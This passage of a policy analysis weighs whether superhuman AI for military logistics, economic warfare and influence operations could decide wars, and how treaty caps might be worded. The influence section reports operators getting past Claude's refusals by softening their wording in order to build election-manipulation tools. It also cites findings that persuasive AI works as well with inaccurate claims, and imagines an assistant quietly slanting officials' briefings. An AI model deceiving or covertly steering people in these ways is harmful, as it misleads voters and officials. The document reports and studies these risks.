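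Other recent accounts describe useful but unremarkable systems. Singer's *Inside China's Nascent, AI-Powered Military Logistics System* (2026) reports a Chinese effort to supply troops under fire. In *A U.S. Department of Defense Agency Strengthens Logistics Resilience with AI*, the American company C3 AI advertises its own software, which it says forecasts fuel inventories 120 days ahead for an agency with more than 600 fuel sites. In Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, how AI could help the US military use the transport data in its older systems is still a research question.

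### What planning cannot fix

When the US Army ordered its 1st Infantry Division from Kansas to the Persian Gulf on November 8, 1990, soldiers spent two weeks repainting 6,000 vehicles in desert colors. The division then filled 29 trains, each a mile long, for the two-day trip to Houston, where workers loaded the equipment onto 14 ships in two days. Seven weeks after the order, three of the ships had reached Saudi Arabia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Gets to the Gulf 'Fastest With the Mostest'* (1990). The painting, rail trip and loading account for 18 days of that time. Better planning might have overlapped some of those steps, but it could not have shortened the distance from Texas to Saudi Arabia.

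Over the following decade, the United States became able to deploy forces for war faster, mostly by physical means. Government Executive's *From Strategy to Logistics* (2002) lists more than a dozen bases in or near the region, equipment stored there in advance, loaded ships waiting at sea, and newer transport aircraft.

Some logistics problems in the Gulf War were partly about information. *Desert Shield/Storm Logistics* (1991), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some newly fielded systems lacked repair parts, that units lacked information about parts, and that transport was late. Software could help with all three, but units kept high readiness rates despite these problems.

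Physical capacity limits what any planner can achieve. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) shows that the capacities of aircraft, ships and ports in DART were settings that the user edited. Suppose an army's transport could move at most 10,000 tons a day and its current plan moves 7,000. A perfect plan would raise deliveries by 43 percent, which might be enough to save a failing campaign. But if ordinary commercial software already achieves 9,500 tons, a superhuman planner can add only about 5 percent more. A large advantage over a well-equipped rival would then have to come from more ships and trucks.

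The ceiling that physical capacity sets on logistics planning is less reassuring when the enemy is bombing the ports, because the best plan changes with every strike. An army that replans in minutes could keep its trucks moving while a slower one waits for orders. Over several years, a superhuman planner could also raise the ceiling by advising a government on where to build depots and which ships to buy.

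Copying would erode a lead in planning methods. Waltz reports that the scheduling technology behind DART also worked for factories, airport gates and railway crews, so a rival can buy much of it or hire people who know it. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow from Chinese factories and makers of self-driving vehicles. A rival that copies the software still needs accurate data about its own depots and trucks, and collecting those data may take longer than getting the software.

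Superhuman logistics could therefore decide a war between closely matched armies if supply was their main constraint, as in the earlier example of a force that found more targets than it had the supplies to strike. It probably would not be decisive against a rival with good ordinary software and enough transport.

### One routing program, two customers

A parcel company and an army could buy the same program for planning delivery routes. The program takes a list of depots, destinations, vehicles, loads and deadlines, along with the cost of using each road, and searches for the cheapest set of routes that delivers everything on time. The company's costs are mostly fuel and drivers' wages. The army adds the risk of ambush, calculated for each road as the chance of losing a truck multiplied by the value of the truck and its load. The company can use the same formula for theft. A treaty drafter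 would have to write a cap that restricts the army's copy but not the company's.

A cap on performance might forbid any system that plans routes for more than 10,000 vehicles at once. This would restrict a large parcel company but not an army with 2,000 trucks in the field, which could still use the best software available. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would restrict the army, but also many more freight companies.

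A ban that applied only to armed forces would have the same gap as the earlier cap on border surveillance, because the army could hire the parcel company to plan its deliveries. Extending the ban to contractors would cover any carrier that delivers to a barracks, and would also stop the army from using the program for disaster relief.

Wording based on cargo, such as "systems used to route weapons or ammunition", would exempt the parcel company. But an army could evade it by labelling every load as a numbered pallet, because the routing program needs only weights, volumes and deadlines. The wording also leaves out food, fuel and spare parts, and an army short of fuel can't fight. If the drafter adds fuel, the cap also covers systems that route civilian tankers to air bases. A general clause about military purpose would require inspectors to judge what each delivery was for.

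ARTIV suggests a more promising distinction, since parcel companies don't plan against an enemy. The cap could cover "any AI system that plans supply movements against the expected actions of an adversary". The army could comply by separating prediction from route planning. Its intelligence officers would guess which bridges the enemy will bomb, mark those roads as ones to avoid where possible, and feed the result into the ordinary program, just as a company would enter data on likely floods or strikes. The word "AI" would also be disputed, because the part of ARTIV that finds the routes is conventional optimization.

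The best of these options may be to forbid connecting advanced routing software to military supply databases. DART imported its movement plans from the US military's worldwide command network, and an army-wide planner would need a similar link, but the parcel company would not. To check for the link, inspectors would need access to secret networks. They would also have to keep checking, because an army could test the software on civilian freight for years and connect it in the first week of a war.

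Export controls avoid some of this difficulty by restricting particular products and documents. The cover of Berliner and colleagues' description of DART carries a warning that American law restricts the document's export. That restriction could keep foreigners from obtaining one program, but it did not limit how well the United States could plan.

A government worried about a rival's logistics might do better to seek limits on landing ships, transport aircraft and forward stocks, which inspectors can count. Routing software could still help the rival use its permitted ships more fully, but it couldn't increase their capacity.

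## Could superhuman economic warfare be decisive?

A state can gain an economic advantage over a rival by damaging the rival's economy, for example by blocking its payments or its supply of some metal, or by growing so much faster that the rival can no longer compete. A narrow AI tool could help cause such damage, and negotiators could at least try to describe that tool. Growth, however, would come from thousands of civilian uses of AI, most of them not directed at any rival.

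### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few states can do so much economic damage to others. It describes finance, supply chains and the internet as networks of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few nodes become hubs with far more ties than the rest. Hubs also save money, because 11,000 banks would need about 60 million private lines to connect every pair, but only 11,000 lines to connect through a shared hub.

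SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, became a hub in this way. It carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did.

To exploit a hub, a state needs legal or physical control of it, and laws and agencies that let the state give it orders. The state can then read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out, the *chokepoint effect*. In their account, the United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent but lacks the domestic institutions to cut another country off. Neither effect is likely with a commodity that has many sellers and needs no shared infrastructure.

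Governments already know about hubs as large as SWIFT, so superhuman software would be more useful for finding obscure ones. For example, a missile maker might buy a part from ten suppliers in six countries, and all ten suppliers might buy the same coating from one plant. A ministry that looked only at the suppliers would miss this weak point, but a program that combined customs records, invoices and shipping data might find it.

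The software could also choose targets. A government that wants to restrict five of 5,000 traded goods has about 26 quadrillion combinations to choose from. It can't just pick the five that would each do the most damage if blocked alone, because blocking one good may achieve nothing unless its substitute is blocked too. It also has to account for the harm to its own firms and its allies.

Predicting evasion might matter most. If an embargo stops 100 shipments a month but middlemen in other countries reroute 60 of them, the target loses 40. Software that predicted the new routes well enough to limit rerouting to 20 shipments would double the loss to 80, without any new law or hub.

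But a state that controls no hub and no scarce good has nothing to withhold, however good its software. The rival can also use the same kind of software, with better data, to examine its own economy and stock up on the coating before anyone cuts it off. The software would do the most harm where the rival could see a dependency but not fix it in time.

### China's minerals

Other countries depend on China in this way for several minerals. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reported in November 2025 that China accounted for 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2024. Gallium is a metal used in power electronics and radio components. The article also reported that Western governments were funding new refineries, but that none would reach a useful scale within a year. For rare earths, Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*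 puts China's share at about 69 percent of production and 85 percent of processing capacity.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Most observers saw this as retaliation for American limits on chip exports, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and on 9 October it introduced much broader rules. A company outside China would need Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 percent of it, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

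Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China then suspended the October rules for a year. In return, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its own export controls to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The truce is now being renewed for short periods. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Two weeks later it extended the separate suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that general licensing and the ban on exports to American military users remain in force. The day after the second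 extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China.

The timing suggests that a state controlling a supply can win a concession within weeks. It is weak evidence about superhuman targeting, because anyone who reads the published production figures could pick gallium as a target. The concession was also modest. The United States delayed a trade rule and lowered some tariffs but gave up no territory or ally.

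### How often do sanctions work?

Winning a war without fighting would take much larger concessions. The best-known evidence that economic pressure can obtain them comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who studied 115 uses of sanctions from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, about a third.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only 5, or about 4 percent of all the cases. He found that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others. In 8 he saw no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were indeterminate.

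Pape and Elliott continued the debate in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, and neither side conceded. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis to 174 cases. E-IR, an international relations website, cites that edition for a success rate of around a third for American sanctions, and calls this the most optimistic benchmark.

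Much of the gap comes from the two sides asking different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions work without force and leaves aside whether they make force more effective. The second question matters at least as much to a general staff. Economic pressure may have helped in some of the 18 cases that force settled.

Pape also gives reasons to expect failure. Nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship before they yield to foreigners, competent governments find substitutes for what they lose, and rulers can shift the burden onto their political opponents. Better software could help an attacker anticipate substitutes and perhaps find measures that hurt the rulers themselves. A better choice of embargoed goods seems less likely to weaken nationalism.

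The two world wars suggest that economic warfare takes time. Harrison (2023) concludes in *Economic Warfare* that modern economies are resilient under attack and that economic warfare is slow but eventually powerful. He sees it as part of wars of attrition, where it complements military force but cannot replace it. A superhuman tool for economic warfare might therefore help win a long war that armies were also fighting. To win a war alone, it would have to do economic damage much faster than was done in either world war.

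### The plan Britain dropped in 1914

The British Admiralty may once have planned to defeat Germany quickly by shutting it out of the world economy. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues this in *Planning Armageddon*, which Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Roundtable Review*. Britain dominated merchant shipping, finance and communications, so it could deny Germany these services and keep using them itself. A financial panic in 1907 had convinced many observers that the world economic system was already fragile.

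In Lambert's account, the Committee of Imperial Defence endorsed the plan in December 1912, with the prime minister and eight other senior ministers present. Ministers then authorized the Admiralty in advance to begin parts of it as soon as war broke out. The campaign started in August 1914, and political support began to crumble within weeks. Bankers and shippers who expected to profit from sales to Germany pressed the Cabinet to relax the campaign, while the Foreign Office passed on protests from neutral countries. American cotton growers had borrowed against a crop they suddenly could not ship, three months before midterm elections. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that the War Office had never taken much interest in a plan that gave the army no part. The government fell back on a more traditional blockade.

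Critics of Lambert argue that flaws in his evidence and method make his central claim untenable, and that he has not shown that Britain in 1912 believed it had a strategy for quick and bloodless victory. Even if Lambert is right, Britain abandoned the strategy before anyone could learn whether it worked.

Software could have eased one of the navy's problems. Epstein and colleagues describe how merchants used the telegraph to change a ship's destination or a cargo's buyer in mid-voyage, which made cargoes almost impossible to track. Naval intelligence got help from Lloyd's of London, which insured much of the world's shipping. A superhuman planner could have followed the cargoes, and might have warned ministers about the cotton crop before August. But it could not have removed the conflict between attacking the world economy and making a living from it. The plan was possible because of Britain's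 hold on trade, which also gave British bankers and shippers a reason to oppose it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Outgrowing a rival avoids that conflict, at least at first, because a country that grows faster does not need to hurt its customers. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, through faster growth. He calls the argument speculative and treats his conclusions as tentative.

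For most of recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger stays larger by the same ratio. Davidson expects this to change once AGI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then add labor by building computers and robots, whose output would pay for still more of them. Growth would become *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage rate keeps rising.

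To illustrate this, Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output today, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the equation to two blocs that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and do not trade. If k is 0.0005 a year, the first starts growing at 3 percent a year and the second at 2 percent.

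| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output soon after year 33, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth, with output doubling every couple of years, and he thinks advanced technology could eventually allow output to double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

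The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it went alone, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The analogy works if the factor of eight applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since a 25 percent share cannot itself rise eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent.

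No country makes everything it needs, and one that cut off trade would have to rebuild whole industries, such as the manufacture of machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader whose economy was doubling every year or faster could absorb a temporary loss, or could separate from its trading partners gradually.

He finds another objection more convincing, that followers can copy the leader. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart, train its own AI on the answers of a rival's model, or hire people who know how the technology works. American companies would also have strong reasons to help. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so competing AI companies would sell their services to, for example, a German manufacturer, which would build the new robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid some of American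 companies' most profitable sales.

Defenders of the argument can answer that copying takes time. If AI lets the leader advance at 100 times the normal pace and a follower needs six months to copy a product, the leader will have made 50 years of normal progress by the time the follower finishes. This reply assumes that human engineers do the copying. A follower with AI six months behind the leader's would copy faster too, and whether it could keep up depends on how quickly AI was improving during those months.

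Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports. A leader could then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He deliberately doesn't consider whether other countries would go to war to prevent this, though a nuclear-armed rival might at least threaten to.

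### A model of a lead that grows

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026) studies the same possibility with a simulation of two competing economies. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which the gap between leader and follower widens over time and the follower becomes less and less able to close it, so a large but shrinking lead does not qualify.

The model tracks the gap in AI quality, how widely each economy uses AI, and computing infrastructure. The author's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes three mechanisms that can widen the gap. In an *intelligence explosion*, better AI speeds up AI development. In a *development flywheel*, wide use generates data that improve the models, which leads to wider use. In a *hardware moat*, the leader spends its AI income on more computing power, which raises that income further. This can work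 even if rivals copy the technology fairly freely, because they still can't afford as many machines.

The analysis covered 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. An intelligence explosion played a part in 96 percent of those runs, which took a median of about 10 years to reach that point. Only 82 runs reached it by accumulation alone, nearly all through the hardware moat, and they took a median of about 14.5 years.

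These percentages depend on which assumptions the author chose to combine, so a result of 50 percent doesn't mean the outcome has an even chance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* says its results are not calibrated forecasts. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries, and it measures income, which a state must still turn into military power.

The follower's chances depend on when it acts and which mechanism it faces. One simulated response, *full stack denial*, slows the leader's AI research and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower waited until the leader had five times its income, full stack denial still prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of the accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of the intelligence explosions.

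Both arguments rely mainly on general AI. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World" of specialized systems with an "Agent World" of systems that may amount to AGI. The Agent World's economy grows faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make it about two-thirds larger than the Tool World's after twenty years. Limiting how general AI systems can be would therefore do more than any cap on specific domains to stop one country from outgrowing the others, although a country might still use narrow tools to build a lasting lead in hardware.

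### Finding words for the treaty

Drafters who wanted to cap economic warfare might start with a clause such as "no party shall use AI above level X to identify another party's economic dependencies." But carmakers routinely identify such dependencies when they trace their suppliers' suppliers to protect themselves from shortages, since many of those suppliers are abroad. A central bank does the same when it studies which foreign banks could bring down banks in its own country.

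A general clause about purpose would be hard to apply, because the same policy can serve different purposes. Pape distinguishes economic sanctions, which are meant to change a government's political behavior, from trade wars, which are meant to win better terms of trade, and from economic warfare, which is meant to weaken a rival's military capability. A Chinese licensing rule for rare earths could be any of the three, depending on whether Beijing wanted a change in American foreign policy, lower tariffs or fewer American missiles. The rule and the software that designed it would look the same in each case. A treaty that covered all three would regulate ordinary trade policy, and one that covered only economic warfare would depend on what officials said they intended.

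Governments can limit actions more easily than tools. Clark Hill explains that China's first step after Busan was to suspend six of its October announcements, which it identified by number. The suspension covered only those six, so the licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force. Exporters would notice quickly if China broke its promise, but the suspension does not limit how well either government can plan its next measures.

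Growth would be even harder to limit by treaty. Davidson points out that a country could outgrow the world without aggression or breaking any international norm. A treaty might cap each party's share of world output at half, but a country near the cap would then have to hold back its farms and hospitals as well as its arms factories. Alternatively, the treaty could require the leading country to sell its AI to everyone, because the spread of AI to other countries is the main obstacle to outgrowing the world. But those sales would also give rivals technology they could use for military purposes.

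A ban on economic warfare could also make it easier for one country to outgrow the rest. Full stack denial means attacking the leader's economy through its chokepoints, so a follower that agreed to the ban would lose one of its few ways to keep the gap from widening.

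## Could superhuman influence operations be decisive?

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people in another country believe or do, usually by a state that hides its role. It could win a war if it made a rival abandon an ally, refuse to mobilize or accept terms it would otherwise reject. AI has already beaten expert humans at persuasion in controlled tests, whereas superhuman logistics is still hypothetical.

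To defeat a state through influence operations, a system would have to persuade individuals, reach enough of them, withstand the other side's replies, and change what the government does. The effects of these four steps multiply, so one weak step limits the whole operation. Suppose a country of 10 million voters is about to hold a referendum on leaving an alliance. A rival's chatbots talk to 5 percent of the voters and would turn 10 percent of those against the alliance, but public warnings halve that to 25,000 people. Each of them switches sides, so the margin moves by 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point. That would change the result only if the referendum was very close.

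### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In the largest study of persuasion by AI, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence.

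Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, mattered more, raising persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

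Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Several of the same researchers then tested AI against experts in work funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. One group of persuaders was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers,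 who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, trailed AI by 5.9 points.

In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

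This may also limit how much better a future system could be. When the slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, its persuasive effect fell by about four points. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so tripling the claims again, to more than 100, might add only another four points, and few people would read that much. A superhuman persuader could choose better arguments, but people's reading speed would still limit how many they could take in.

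AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An operation would therefore have to talk to people shortly before a decision or keep talking to them, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

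### Getting people to listen

The researchers paid their participants to hold these conversations, which a foreign government usually cannot do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting voters' attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Their chatbots used models from late 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they would not persuade voters who never open the chat.

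Field experiments give a much lower estimate of what campaigns achieve. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 experiments on American voters and adds nine new ones. The average effect on candidate choice was zero in both sets. This is consistent with the chatbot results, because most voters in a general election already have a party, while many people asked about a policy have not thought much about it.

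An average of zero can also hide groups that a campaign could persuade. Kalla and Broockman write in their summary that the organization Working America ran early experiments in one state to find such voters, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls and intuition. A system that ran thousands of these experiments at once might find many more such groups, so the past average is a poor guide to what a superhuman campaign could do.

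The best-known foreign operation was Russia's during the 2016 US election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts its staff at 400, its output at almost 1,000 items a week and its estimated reach at 126 million people on Facebook alone. Those figures are a poor measure of its influence. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compared what nearly 1,500 Americans could have seen on Twitter with their survey answers, and found no change in attitudes or voting. According to CSMaP, the New York University center behind the study, 1 percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were unlikely to switch candidates, had far more exposure than others. A sample of that size could miss a small effect,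 and the study covered only one platform.

With AI, an influence operation no longer needs 400 writers. *Generative propaganda* examines a Russia-linked propaganda site that began using AI. The site then published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and its articles remained as persuasive as before in a survey experiment. But publishing more articles doesn't guarantee more readers.

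A recent case in Malaysia shows the difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an election-manipulation service and links it to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data. They ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and invented dossiers about an opposition politician. Someone asked the service for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

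Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread from the fake accounts into real communities, but it could see only part of the operation, so this is weak evidence that the material did not spread. The operators' dashboards showed millions of likes and views, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and artificial views do not persuade anyone. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on Malaysian voters.

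Anthropic also caught people using Claude to write for Russian state media such as Sputnik and RIA Novosti, which already have an audience. Some of that material went on air. Anthropic gives a view count for only one Telegram post, which had about 2,000 views.

### When the other side replies

Simple defenses work well, at least in experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent. Also telling people which way the model would argue made no significant further difference. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants also read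 the warning just before the conversation, so a public information campaign months earlier would probably do less.

Labeling a chatbot as AI does not seem to be enough to make people careful. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. People apparently become more careful when they learn that the speaker wants something from them.

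Rebuttals can also be fast. Kyiv Independent's *Russia-based disinformation network linked to fake story about Zelenska's Bugatti purchase* describes fake American newspapers, run from Russia with AI assistance, that targeted the 2024 US election. The newspapers claimed Ukraine's first lady had bought a $4.8 million car with American money. The BBC and others quickly debunked the story, though some people who saw it may not have seen the correction.

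In all the persuasion experiments described here, participants heard from only one side. A government under attack could use the same models to argue back, and two equally good persuaders might largely cancel out unless one government could keep the other's chatbots away from its citizens. States that censor the internet can do this more easily. A cap on persuasion would therefore be worth more to open societies than to closed ones, making it harder to negotiate.

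### From opinions to decisions

An influence operation can put pressure on a government without converting a majority of the public, though governments can ignore public opinion, especially between elections. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions and charities. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect on actions came from people who already supported the cause. A foreign state could use such a system to get a sympathetic minority to write to legislators or join protests, although signing a petition takes much less effort than either.

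An influence operation might also target something smaller than national policy. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts opposing data center construction in the United States. Local opposition in a few places might be enough to delay a rival's computing capacity, which could matter militarily.

An influence operation aimed at officials would need to persuade very few people. If a cabinet of 15 splits 8 to 7 in favor of defending an ally, changing one minister's mind reverses the decision. A crisis may also last only days, too short a time for the effect to fade. The experiments with paid volunteers are a poor guide to how a minister would respond. In the tests against debaters and laypeople, AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less,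 so knowledge protected them only slightly. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts. Ministers take much of their advice from such people.

False information can reach politicians without a conversation. In 2023 a story spread that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had used two advisers to buy yachts for $75 million. It appeared on a YouTube channel with one video and a handful of subscribers, and then on a site called DC Weekly, according to USM, a Ukrainian outlet. The BBC's *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid* reports that the story reached members of the US Congress while they were considering further aid, and that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to an article containing it. Senator Thom Tillis, who supported the aid, complained about the story on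 the Senate floor.

In WNYC Studios' *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists*, the reporter Steven Lee Myers said the effects of influence operations were hard to measure. Greene called funding Ukraine corrupt, and the story may have given her an argument for a vote she had already decided on.

A more dangerous route would be an AI assistant that officials already use. If a ministry's staff write their briefings with a foreign company's model, that company's government could influence them without fake accounts. A slight slant across thousands of briefings would be hard to notice, and the staff might trust the assistant more than a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern, that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This route is still hypothetical, since the operations described above relied on fake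 accounts, fake outlets and state media. But it is the one most likely to make persuasion decisive, because the assistant already reaches officials and its slant might go unanswered.

### A ten-point ceiling

Negotiators who wanted persuasion on the list would have to describe a system that can sell insurance, raise money for charity and campaign lawfully for a party, but can also impersonate a rival's citizens. Anthropic's usage policy distinguishes these uses and forbids deceptive political campaigns. Enforcing that is hard even for a company that can monitor its own model, and an inspector from another country would see much less. When Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, they negotiated milder wording and kept building.

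A limit on capability would avoid judgments about purpose. It might read: "No party shall deploy an AI system that, in a text conversation of up to 15 minutes, moves average agreement with a policy statement by more than 10 points out of 100." The 10-point limit is just above 9.9, the estimate for the best individual human in the 2026 experiments, so the clause should forbid only superhuman persuasion. The table applies the clause to published results. The first four rows come from the 2025 study and the last two from the 2026 experiments, which used different issues and participants.

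| System | Points moved | Under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | Allowed |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | Forbidden |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | Forbidden |
| 2026 experiments, AI at full speed | 13.9 | Forbidden |
| 2026 experiments, AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 | Allowed |

The clause would forbid general chatbots that people use for ordinary work. It would cover one version of GPT-4o but not an earlier one. A state could also pass the test by making its system write short, slow messages, then remove the delay afterwards. Changing the instructions might be enough, since the 2025 models averaged 8.3 points when told to be persuasive and 10.6 when told to use facts.

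The Malaysian service would probably escape altogether, because fake accounts that post and repost don't hold 15-minute conversations. A system built to mobilize supporters might escape too. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a method changed attitudes and how much it changed behavior. The fact-based approach was the best of eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

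Even an honest test would be imprecise. With about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, the 2026 experiments had a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so a measured score of 10 could reflect a true score anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5. AI's lead over humans also varied by topic, from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. The participants were British, so to learn whether a system could persuade Taiwanese conscripts, inspectors would have to test it on Taiwanese people. Taiwan would be very unlikely to allow such tests of a rival's most persuasive system on its citizens.

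Cheaper tests don't directly measure how well a model persuades people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests whether one model can persuade another that plays a voter. Nearly every model succeeded more than half the time, but the voter was always OpenAI's o4-mini, which may not respond as people do. Human raters can judge how persuasive a message looks, but Chen and colleagues note that such ratings rarely match its actual effect. Computing power is also a poor proxy for persuasiveness, because post-training made a small open model as persuasive as GPT-4o.

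Governments could do more about the other links without a treaty or a rival's consent. They could warn the public before a vote, choose carefully which AI assistants their ministries use, and require platforms to verify accounts.

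## How well have decisive military technologies been foreseen?

Negotiators who list a domain are forecasting what AI tools will do in war. People have made similar forecasts about other technologies for more than a century, and researchers have checked some of them. The results depend on whether the forecaster was predicting that a technology would exist or that it would decide wars. In 1900, for example, someone might have correctly predicted that aircraft would bomb cities within twenty years. A treaty drafter would also have needed to know whether bombing could force a government to surrender, which strategists still debate.

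*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise hardly helped, and specialists were no better than anyone else at forecasting their own field.

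### Five years for the balloon

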